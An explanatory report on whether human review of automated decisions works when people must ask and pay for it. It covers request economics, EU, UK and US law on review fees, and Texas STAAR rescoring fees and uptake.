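# Human review of automated decisions when the person affected must ask and pay for it

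## What human review on request is, and what decides whether anyone asks

Under human review on request, a decision that software makes about someone takes effect, and a person with the power to change it reviews it only if someone affected asks. As a running example, suppose Dana renews her car insurance online. The insurer's software puts her in a higher-risk group than last year and adds $100 to her premium. No employee sees the file. Near the bottom of the renewal notice, the insurer offers customers a review by a member of staff for $25. Dana suspects that the software has counted another driver's accident against her. To prove it, she would have to get a letter from her previous insurer, fill in a form and wait, perhaps for a month. If she does nothing, she pays the extra $100.

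The surcharge is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes with no meaningful human part in it before it takes effect. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes the example of an insurer that bases premiums on a risk score in this way. The insurer is the decision-maker because it is responsible for what its software does. The default is what happens if Dana does nothing. The $25 is the fee. The letter, the form and the waiting are friction, which is the time, effort, knowledge and worry involved in a request. Uptake is the share of people able to ask for review who do so.

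Automated decisions in this strict sense are still fairly uncommon, or at least few companies report them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making them in 2024. Many firms involve a person somewhere in the process and so fall outside the definition. But review after the decision now matters more because the law has changed. UK law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of that prohibition with a duty to provide four safeguards. The decision-maker must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain "human intervention" and let them contest the result. The decision-maker must provide the information without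 being asked, but the person affected has to initiate the other three.

The ICO calls human review on request "human intervention". Its draft guidance of March 2026, which was open for comment until 29 May (ICO, 2026), distinguishes this from "human involvement", in which a person plays a real part in making the decision before it takes effect. Human intervention comes after the decision, case by case, when people ask for it, as the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. This is human involvement, so the warning is not an automated decision. In the second, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and,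 as at Dana's insurer, nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

Spot checks, in which the decision-maker has staff review a sample of decisions, do not count as human involvement because some decisions are never checked. They do not count as human intervention either, because the person affected does not start them; the ICO treats the right to intervention as something that a person "actively exercises". Spot checks may still find errors, but Dana cannot rely on one covering her case. Under automatic referral, a rule sends certain cases to a reviewer without any request (every surcharge above $500, for example), so she can rely on it only if her case fits the rule.

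Decision-makers may choose among these. On recruitment tools, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* lets employers either put a person into the decision or automate fully and apply the safeguards afterwards. Human involvement takes staff time on every decision, while review on request takes it only when someone asks. If one customer in a thousand asks, the insurer needs about a thousandth as many reviews. The ICO wants reviewers to be trained and to have real authority to change the result, but the amount of human attention still depends on how many people in Dana's position ask for a review.

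### The reckoning behind a request

Should Dana ask? Let *p* be her chance of success and *G* what she gains if she wins. Let *f* be the fee and *h* the friction, valued in money, that is, what she would pay to be spared the form, the letter and the month of wondering. With a plain fee she bears *f* and *h* whatever happens, and gains *G* with probability *p*. She asks if

*pG* > *f* + *h*

A refundable fee is one that the decision-maker returns, or never charges, if the review succeeds. Dana then loses the fee only if she loses the review, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and the test becomes

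*pG* > (1 − *p*)*f* + *h*

Suppose Dana's chance of success is 0.4, the gain is the $100 surcharge, the fee is $25, and she would pay $30 to avoid the friction. (UK organisations cannot charge a fee in most circumstances, according to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, but this example is not set in a particular country.) Her expected gain is $40 in every row below. The last column gives the chance of success above which she would ask.

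| Fee | Friction | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does she ask? | Asks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $40 | $30 | Yes | 30% |
| $25, refundable | $30 | $40 | $45 | No | 44% |
| $25, plain | $30 | $40 | $55 | No | 55% |
| $25, refundable | $2.50 | $40 | $17.50 | Yes | 22% |
| $25, plain | $2.50 | $40 | $27.50 | Yes | 27.5% |

Solving the two conditions for *p* gives a threshold of (*f* + *h*)/*G* with a plain fee and (*f* + *h*)/(*G* + *f*) with a refundable one.

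The refund is worth *p* × *f* to Dana, which is $10 here, and it is worth less if she is less confident. Cutting the friction from $30 to $2.50 is worth $27.50 to her whatever she thinks of her chances. Whether a $25 fee deters her therefore depends on the friction. It does when added to $30 of friction, but not when the request takes two minutes. Friction of more than $40 would deter her even from a free review. The size of the surcharge also matters. With the refundable fee and the original friction, she would ask at the same 40% chance if the surcharge were more than $112.50.

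Economists use the same arithmetic for court appeals, where a human judge makes the first decision. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a litigant who would spend $40,000 on an appeal for a reversal worth $250,000. The appeal is worthwhile for the litigant if the chance of winning exceeds 16%. But it would also cost the opponent and the court a total of $60,000, so it is worthwhile for society only if the chance exceeds 40%. People who want to charge for review base their case on this difference between what a request costs the person making it and what it costs in total.

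Cost also affects *which* people ask, an effect called screening. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (Shavell, 1996) explains it most clearly, in a footnote. People who suffered an error expect a higher return from an appeal than people who did not. If the cost of appealing lies between the two returns, only people who suffered an error appeal. A fee can raise a cost that is below both returns into this range, and a subsidy can lower a cost that is above both.

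Whether a fee screens well depends on how much friction was there before it. Suppose Dana's insurer has a second customer, whom the software surcharged correctly but who still has a 5% chance of winning a review. That customer's expected gain is $5, and Dana's is $40. If friction is $2.50, both would ask for a free review. A plain $25 fee raises the cost to $27.50, so Dana would still ask but the other customer wouldn't. If friction is $30, only Dana would ask for a free review, and the fee would deter Dana too. The screening result also depends on people having a good idea of whether the decision was wrong, and on their having similar gains and costs. Shavell separately considers what happens when each of these assumptions doesn't hold.

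### What is missing from the formula

The formula describes a person who knows that review exists, but many people don't know this. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 41% of respondents had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, the lowest figure for any of the six data rights listed. Awareness of data rights in general has been rising in the UK, but in the ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025*, 24% of 8,019 online adults still knew of none of the rights put to them. The figure was 44% among 500 people with little or no digital familiarity, whom the pollsters reached by telephone. The report has no separate figure for automated decisions. These numbers probably overstate the problem for someone in Dana's position, because the ICO's draft guidance has decision-makers explain how to ask for review when they deliver the decision. But they do suggest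 that most people have no other information to rely on if the notice is vague.

Dana also has to guess *p*. If she puts her chance at 20% when it is really 40%, her expected gain drops to $20, and even a free review with $30 of friction no longer seems worth requesting. Some people who don't complain report this kind of pessimism. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of users whose content online platforms had taken down. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had not, and some of those who had not said they did not know how or did not expect a response. In an Australian survey reported by IT Brief Australia, 56% of people who had not raised a privacy concern felt that it would make no difference, 51% that it would be too hard or slow, and 40% did not know how to act. The first two answers roughly correspond to a low *p* and a high *h*, though privacy complaints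 differ from challenges to automated decisions, and reasons for doing nothing are easy to give after the fact.

An explanation of the decision often won't help much with the guess. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined the standard kinds of explanation, such as the counterfactual ("with a salary $3,000 higher, you would have got the loan"). They show that even when such an explanation clashes with common sense, it reveals at most that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, which isn't enough to overturn the decision about this person. On their account, a reversal is justified by wrong data about the person, relevant evidence that the software didn't use, or disagreement about the person among equally well-supported models. Dana's complaint is about wrong data, and she can prove it with a letter. A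 customer harmed by a badly fitted model has no such letter, and may have no way of finding out that other, equally good models would have given a different result.

The formula also ignores timing, although the friction comes today and the gain comes weeks later. Suppose that Dana values anything in the future at 70 cents on the dollar. If she asks for a free review today, the friction counts as $30 and the gain as $28, so she doesn't ask. If she plans to ask tomorrow, the friction is also in the future and counts as only $21, against the same $28 gain. She sincerely plans to do it tomorrow, but the next day she faces the original figures and puts it off again, until the deadline passes. She never decides against review, but an insurer that counts requests would assume she was satisfied.

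Finally, people care about more than the $100. Some want a person to hear them out, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on automated decisions, connects human review with the idea that it can "uphold human dignity". If being heard is worth $20 to Dana whether or not she wins, the value of asking rises from $40 to $60, and she asks even with the plain fee. Motives other than money can also discourage people from asking. Lens interviewed 59 people in New York whose welfare benefits officials had reduced or stopped, and found that their choice to appeal or not depended on how caseworkers had treated them, how they reacted to powerlessness and stigma, and whom they knew, especially other clients. Officials made those decisions, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to software. Software can't mistreat people in person as a caseworker can, but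 being flagged by it presumably still carries a stigma.

### From one request to the whole system

Dana's choice is about her own premium. For the system as a whole, what matters is how many wrong decisions the reviews put right:

errors corrected = decisions × error rate × uptake among the wronged × share of those errors that reviewers correct

Suppose the insurer's software issues 100,000 surcharges a year and 5% of them, or 5,000, are wrong. (Like Dana, these numbers are invented.) If 2% of the wronged customers ask for review, reviewers see 100 of the errors. If they correct 60% of those, 60 people get their money back and 4,940 don't. Perfect reviewers would raise the 60 to 100. If 20% of the wronged customers asked, the same imperfect reviewers would raise it to 600. The number of refunds depends on the share of wronged customers who ask multiplied by the share of their cases that reviewers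 correct, so when very few ask, training reviewers better helps few people.

If another 50 customers ask although their surcharge was correct, and all of them lose, reviewers will have looked at 150 cases and changed 60. The overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions changed in favour of the person who asked, is then 40%. That is a reasonable first guess at *p* for someone who knows nothing special about her own case, and it is the figure used for Dana above. It is a very poor estimate of the error rate, which is 5%.

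The best argument for letting people select the cases comes from the same numbers. Of the 150 requests, 100 involved errors, while a random check of 150 surcharges would find seven or eight. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued more generally that losing parties in court have information about mistakes, and that a right to appeal makes use of it while the higher tribunal hears only a fraction of cases. For automated decisions, the argument is only as strong as the information people have, and anyone without a letter like Dana's may not have much.

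Two of the formula's terms need care. "Uptake among the wronged" covers only errors that hurt the person. If the software puts a reckless driver in the cheapest group, the driver has no reason to ask for a review, so review on request won't find the mistake. "Error rate" depends on what counts as an error, and Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses. A decision is *normatively* correct if it matches the fact the decision-maker was trying to predict, as when a bank lends to a person who will in fact repay. It is *epistemically* correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment, given the person's real characteristics, and the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept. The bank's actual decision rests on an estimated probability and the data on file, so a bad model or bad data can make it epistemically incorrect. Even with a flawless model, the bank will refuse some people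 who would have repaid. Reviewers can fix a wrong entry in a file, but they mostly can't tell that a particular applicant with a poor record would have repaid. For the same system, counting errors in the normative sense therefore gives a higher error rate and a lower share corrected than counting them in the epistemic sense, and the formula works only if both terms use the same sense.

It also leaves out any effect that review has before someone requests it. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal makes adjudicators decide better, even in cases that nobody appeals. A risk model can't respond to that threat, but the company that runs it may, if reversals cost it money or embarrass it. The threat is weaker if the company expects few people to request review.

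Saying that human oversight "survives" a fee or a laborious form could mean two things. The first is that a person wronged by the software can get a human to review and correct the decision, for less money and effort than the correction is worth. The measure of this is the share of wronged people who request a review, multiplied by the share of errors in their cases that reviewers correct. The second is that the decision-maker or a regulator learns from the reviews where the software goes wrong, and somebody then fixes it. The ICO wants both. It asks decision-makers to monitor the results of reviews because, if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system itself may have a fault.

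A review can provide a remedy without serving as a check on the system, or serve as a check without providing much of a remedy. Suppose the insurer's software put another driver's accident in Dana's record because it confuses customers who share a name and date of birth. A reviewer who corrects her file and closes the case has given her a remedy but hasn't fixed the software. If the reviewer also passes the case to the engineers, they may make a repair that helps hundreds of people who never asked for a review. A handful of requests can therefore be a decent check, even though it is a very poor remedy for everyone the fault has already hit. Evidence from human decisions is discouraging about whether decision-makers can be trusted to run this check themselves, without waiting for requests. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, examines the US Board of Veterans'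 Appeals, which picked draft decisions at random for a team of attorneys to correct before they went out. Across more than 500,000 cases, those that got this extra review fared no better than the rest, and the authors conclude that the Board used the programme to give Congress and other overseers an appearance of accuracy.

A request that exposes a fault is also worth far more than the person making it will collect. Shavell's work on appeals describes the general case, in which a litigant undervalues a reversal because some of its benefit goes to other people. If the mix-up of names makes 400 other customers overpay by $100 each, the total is $40,000, none of which is included in Dana's *G*. With the refundable fee, her expected cost is $45 and her expected gain is $40, so a $5 difference keeps her from asking for a review.

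## What the law says about charging for review

In the European Union, Dana's insurer probably could not charge her the $25. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. If the person asks, the company must then let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 12(5) bars the company from charging for anything it does in response.

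The exception is for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", especially repetitive ones. The company may then either refuse or charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs, but it must prove that the request meets this standard. The fee is therefore a defence against abuse, and companies can't charge it for ordinary requests. A first request from Dana, with a letter from her old insurer attached, would clearly not qualify. Even a large number of requests may not be enough. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "excessive" in a parallel rule on complaints to data protection authorities, and held that an authority must show abusive intent and not just count the complaints.

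Article 22 permits automated decisions in a third case, when EU or national law authorises them. That law must contain suitable measures to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't require those measures to include human intervention. A tax office that automates its decisions under a national statute may therefore have to provide only the safeguards in that statute.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Articles 12(5) and 22 of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the new Article 22, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, though the right to human intervention would stay. The change to Article 12(5) matters more for fees, because a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Both changes would take effect only if the European Parliament and the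 Council agree to them.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, 22C contains the four safeguards described earlier, and 22D lets ministers make further regulations. Article 22C does not mention price. The ICO advises that organisations usually can't charge, with the same exception as in Article 12(5), and that they have a month to respond, or up to three in some circumstances. But it wrote this advice for the old Article 22 and has marked it as under review because of the 2025 Act. The general rule on fees presumably still applies, since the Act did not set out to introduce charges, though a clear statement from the ICO would settle the question.

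### Online platforms and platform work

The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules for how online platforms moderate content and accounts. Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it removes a post, suspends an account or rejects a report of illegal content. It may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, so a user who complains is entitled to some human involvement that they might not get otherwise.

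Article 21 adds a second stage, in which the user can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body must be free for users or charge them only a nominal fee. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, users will usually pay little or nothing, but they should check each body's fees before they apply. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and reimburses the user's other reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith.

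This fee is refundable, and the user also gets back money spent on preparing the request, such as the cost of obtaining a document, but nothing for time or worry. However, the European Commission notes that the bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, so the user's chance of success is the chance that the body agrees multiplied by the chance that the platform then complies.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers delivery riders, drivers and others who find work through an app. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A suspended rider therefore doesn't have to know about any right, fill in a form or pay to have a person decide the case.

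Article 11 provides review on request for other decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job. The platform must explain the decision, name a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. Workers' representatives can make the request where national law allows it, which could spare a worker much of the effort. The two weeks for an answer run from the request, but the two weeks for correcting a decision that infringes the worker's rights run from the adoption of "the decision". If that means the original decision, a rider who requests review on day ten may wait until day 24 for an answer, ten days after the platform should have corrected the error.

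Article 11 neither sets a fee for review nor forbids one. The directive's Article 9(6) requires platforms to provide tools for moving personal data to another service "free of charge", so a platform could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out of Article 11. That argument fails for decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because review of those is free anyway. But the directive also covers decisions that software only *supported*. If a manager refuses to pay a rider on the software's recommendation, after really considering the case, the rider can request review under Article 11 but may have no right to it under Article 22. Member states could close this gap, since they may adopt rules more favourable to workers.

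Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is too soon for a reliable count of how many did. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a law firm's survey from earlier that year, found that the work was still at an early stage and that several governments had not yet published a draft bill. Riders in those countries may have to wait for the rights described here.

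### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions. Two states will have such a right from 1 January 2027, and neither specifies the price of a review.

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on 24 July 2025, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The rules let people opt out of having software make significant decisions about them in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The appeal must be easy to use and take few steps, but the exception doesn't explicitly require it to be free.

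The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and it has a reason to prefer appeals. In an invented example, a lender refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants. If 3% of all applicants opt out, staff must handle 300 cases by hand. If the lender offers appeals instead and 3% of the refused applicants use them, staff handle 60, though the two percentages may differ in practice. Appeals save staff time only if few people use them, so a lender that chose them for that reason has little reason to encourage them. Before adopting the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency removed language that would have had businesses evaluate, as part of their risk assessments, whether human involvement was needed.

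Colorado gives people a more direct, though qualified, right to human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services, even if the decision is not fully automated. If the outcome is adverse, the company or public body must explain within 30 days what part the software played and how to challenge the result. If the person asks, it must also give them an opportunity for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

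The bill doesn't mention a fee, which leaves open whether that phrase allows one. The state attorney general has to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The first draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists seven factors for judging what is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the size of the company and the marginal cost of the review. The company has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If someone has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result.

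A company could argue from the cost factor that a paid review might be reasonable even where a free one would not be. If a review costs a lender $60 in staff time and the loan is small, the lender might be entitled to refuse the review. An applicant with a good case would then be better off with a $25 review than with none. The argument's weakness is that it would let a company charge for something the law requires it to do, simply by showing that doing it is expensive.

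The draft's one explicit rule on fees could support either allowing or banning a charge for review. It forbids companies to charge people for checking their identity, and if a company wants a notarised statement, it must pay the notary. One reading is that the drafters considered fees and banned only this one. The other is that there would be little point in making the identity check free if the company could charge for the review that follows. The second reading seems to fit the rest of the draft better, because the draft also requires companies to keep the number of steps in a request to a minimum and forbids them to make people open a new account. But this is an inference, and an explicit sentence in the final rules would be more reliable.

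Colorado has been revising its draft rules on automated decisions. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set 26 October 2026 as the closing date for comments, unless the hearing ran longer. By then the department had issued a revised draft, and Crenshaw (2026) had objected to it in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argued that the section on human review still went beyond the statute, which in the Chamber's view requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision. The Chamber also asked that no duties apply until at least twelve months after the final rules were published. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations"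 at first.

Health insurance has the most carefully built price rule of all. When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds, federal regulations under the Affordable Care Act let the patient take the refusal to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. It makes no difference whether software or a person made the refusal. The insurer pays for the review. In the federal version of the process, patients pay nothing. A state that runs its own process may let patients be charged a filing fee only if its law already authorised one on 18 November 2015, and the fee has to meet four conditions:

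- It is no more than $25.
- The patient gets it back if the reviewer reverses the refusal.
- Patients for whom it would be an undue financial hardship don't pay it.
- No patient pays more than $75 in filing fees in a plan year.

The cap equals the fee in Dana's example, but its effect depends on how much money is at stake. A patient might face the same $30 of friction but be disputing a $2,000 bill instead of a $100 surcharge. A refundable $25 fee then raises the chance of success needed to make a challenge worthwhile from 1.5% to only 2.7%, which is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the $25. The waiver is for people who can't afford it. The annual limit protects people with long illnesses, who may face repeated refusals. A patient who contests ten refusals in a year and loses them all pays $75 instead of $250.

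### The rules side by side

| Rule | Decisions covered | What brings in a human | Price to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | A request | Free unless manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated, with significant effects | A request | Not stated in these articles; presumably as under the GDPR |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Moderation by online platforms | A complaint to the platform | Free |
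| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Moderation by online platforms | A request to an outside body | Free or nominal; the platform pays if the user wins |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Suspension or termination of platform workers, or equivalent harm | The law itself, with no request | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Other important decisions that software takes or supports | A request | Not stated |
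| California, from 2027 | Significant decisions by covered businesses | An appeal, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out | Not stated |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Adverse decisions that software materially influences | A request, if review is commercially reasonable | Not stated |
| US external review | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A request | Free, or up to $25 in some states, with refund, waiver and yearly limit |

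### What the rules leave open

Several of these rules would not help Dana with her surcharge. California's list of significant decisions leaves out insurance. Colorado's includes it, but insurers count as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate statute on insurance algorithms. Even without that provision, a higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the service, or otherwise fundamentally alter it, and an extra $100 might not be. In the EU, the insurer could argue that $100 is not a "similarly significant" effect. If that were right, Article 22 would not apply and so would not stop the insurer from charging her $25 for a review.

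She would still have a free route in the EU, because her complaint is about wrong data. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, however large or small the decision based on it, and Article 12(5) makes this free too. A correction would remove the other driver's accident from her file, though it wouldn't in itself require the insurer to recalculate her premium. Colorado's draft rules would go further by requiring the company to run the decision again with the corrected data when someone has exercised the state's right to correct data and asks for reconsideration. Neither rule helps a customer harmed by a badly fitted model, who has no wrong entry to correct, so the price of review matters more to that customer.

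Some laws exclude whole classes of decision. The Colorado General Assembly excluded content moderation and fraud prevention from its law, so customers have no right under it to a review if a bank's software locks their account because it suspects a stolen identity. It also excluded most decisions by hospitals and health insurers, except those about jobs. California's rules bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy act, so Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects many automated systems to fall outside them. For some hiring decisions, the rules require neither an opt-out nor an appeal if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts most small platforms from its rules on complaints and dispute settlement.

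When a law doesn't mention price, the outcome depends on who can enforce the law. In Colorado only the attorney general can, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. If a company charged Dana $25 for a review that should have been free, she couldn't sue under this law to get the money back. Courts can strike down fees that block access to justice, as the UK Supreme Court did with employment tribunal fees in *UNISON*, but that case didn't involve a company's internal review.

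A ban on fees also does little about costs that aren't called fees. Suppose that Dana's insurer offers free review and takes $20 off the premium of anyone who pays in full within a week. The review takes a month and she can't pay the premium until it ends, so asking for review costs her $20 whether she wins or loses, just as a fee would. With the $30 of friction added, she needs a 50% chance of success to make the request worthwhile, and hers is 40%. It isn't clear that Article 12(5) would cover this, since the insurer charges nothing for the review itself. Dana might also have to pay her previous insurer for the letter she needs as proof, or call a premium-rate phone line to reach the only staff who can help with the form.

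Two of the rules cover costs of this kind. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to reimburse the user's reasonable expenses if the user wins, and Colorado's draft would require the company to pay for any notary it insists on. The revised Colorado draft would also make it easier to gather evidence. If someone else holds relevant data, the company would have 15 days to tell the affected person who holds it and how to exercise their rights there. Crenshaw wants to limit this to the company's direct supplier of the data and extend the deadline to 45 days. If data about the accident on Dana's record had passed through two brokers before reaching her insurer, she would then learn only the second broker's name.

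## Price: what happens to requests when a fee is charged

Since December 2023, software has scored most written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade onwards. A school district or parent who doubts a score can have a person rescore the answer for $50, which the state waives if the score goes up. This refundable fee is like the one in Dana's example, except that the payer is usually a school district with a budget.

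### How Texas scores an answer, and scores it again

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how software and human markers share the scoring. Human markers score answers from a field test, and the agency trains the software, called an "automated scoring engine", to reproduce their scores. The engine must agree with human markers as often as they agree with one another. In the real test, the engine scores every answer written in English and attaches a confidence value to each score. At least a quarter of the answers then go to human markers, whose scores replace the engine's. These include answers that the engine scored with low confidence, often because they fall between two scores, and unusual answers, such as very short ones or ones with unfamiliar vocabulary. The engine's score stands for the rest, and nobody reads those answers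 unless someone asks.

Parents have to file a request through the district's testing staff. The staff must supply a purchase order number, and the district receives the invoice, according to Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional support centre for schools, points out that a new score can't be lower than the old one. The district therefore risks only the fee and its staff's time. If the district misses the deadline, a higher score still helps the pupil but doesn't count towards the school's rating.

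Texas charged the fee before it began using the software. A state official told the San Antonio Report that the state had charged $50 for years, and a school administrator guessed that the fee was meant to stop districts from sending every test back.

### What districts pay

The Dallas school district asked for new scores on more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% went up. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35% went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In 2026 it sent more than 5,100 and 34% went up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Texas Tribune reporting.

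The table below works out the fees for several sets of requests, assuming that the state charged $50 for every one that failed.

| Who asked | Requests | Share raised | Fees on the rest | Fees per raised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | $176,000 | $93 |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | about 450 | 85% | $3,400 | $9 |
| One Dallas high school, 2025 | 59 | 37% | $1,850 | $84 |
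| Alpine, a small rural district, 2025 | 79 | 37% | $2,500 | $86 |
| Dallas, 2026 | 5,100 | 34% | $168,000 | $97 |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | $2.56 million | $192 |

Dallas's actual bill may differ, but Arlington's suggests that the method is about right. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that Arlington paid more than $170,000 for new scores on 4,300 tests. At $50 per failed request, that implies about 3,400 failures and a success rate of around 21%. This is between the rates in Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*, which were 25% for grades 3 to 8 and 16% for high school tests. Star-Telegram also reports a higher cost, over $200,000, which is close to the $218,500 that 4,370 requests would cost before any refunds.

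Districts have reason to spend this much because Texas grades schools from A to F, largely on these tests, and years of failing grades can lead to a state takeover. Arlington's requests raised six schools by a letter grade, but only after the district appealed its ratings because the state had left out the new scores. At the Dallas high school in the table, the new scores moved seven pupils from failing the English test to passing. One could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and another had room for an advanced course. The fees come to about $264 for each of the seven, which seems cheap for sparing a pupil a year of remedial English.

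A family could have asked for the same review, but the school's principal thought parents there, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50. Part of the reason may be that the fee is refunded only if the request succeeds, and a district can spread that risk over many requests. If 35% of requests succeed and the outcomes are independent, a district that sends 5,420 tests can predict its bill to within about 2%. The average cost per request is $32.50 for both, but a family with one child pays either nothing or $50, so it has to be ready to lose the full amount.

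Some districts struggle with the fee too. Cave (2025), in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, written for a teachers' association that campaigns on testing, objects that districts must find the money while many run deficits. In 2026, more than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for new scores. The published totals don't separate requests that began with a parent or show whether wealthier districts ask more often. A district may also abstain for reasons other than money, as North East did when it looked at its pupils' scores and decided that requests wouldn't help them or its schools' ratings.

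When a district pays for reviews, it also chooses which pupils get them. Arlington's superintendent described sending tests from pupils in a "marginal range". The district has a reason to do this, because an extra point near a pass mark can change a school's rating. But it gains little from correcting an engine's two-point error for a pupil in the middle of a performance band, so that pupil's chance of a review depends less on whether the score is wrong than on how much a correction would help the school.

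### From 2,758 requests to 64,489

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 statewide requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Dallas's 4,600 for 2024 is larger than the state's total, so the two must use different units or periods. Dallas counted answers, and a test can contain several. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, puts the number of test-takers in 2026 at more than 3.2 million. Uptake was therefore about 2%, up from 0.7% the year before.

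The fee was $50 throughout, so it can't explain a 23-fold rise in requests. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to greater awareness, as superintendents talked to one another and others learned from news coverage that they could ask. Dallas's share of the state's requests fell from a quarter in 2025 to 8% in 2026, which fits that account. In 2024, most districts probably hadn't thought of asking, rather than having decided against paying $50.

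As requests tripled, the success rate fell. The state had raised nearly 6,200 scores by late July 2025, with some requests still pending, and it raised more than 13,300 in 2026. The additional 43,000 requests produced about 7,000 additional corrections, roughly one for every six requests. At that rate, the next request is worth the fee only if the district values a raised score at $250 or more. Some of the districts that joined in 2026 may have decided that the results did not justify the fees, in which case requests could fall in 2027 even if the fee stays the same.

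Requests rose even though the state had begun doing some of the most valuable reviews for free. Since December 2025 it has automatically rescored essays by pupils within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's notice to districts (2026). One district responded by spending its own money on rescoring for pupils who were two points away. The law will require automatic rescoring in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A new test will replace STAAR that same year (ESC Region 4, *February 2026 Accountability Updates*, 2026).

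Charging for failed requests also moves some of the cost of checking the software from the state to the districts. The state estimates that having people score everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Its net saving between 2023 and 2024 was about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle. The $2.56 million in fees for 2026 is about a quarter of that saving.

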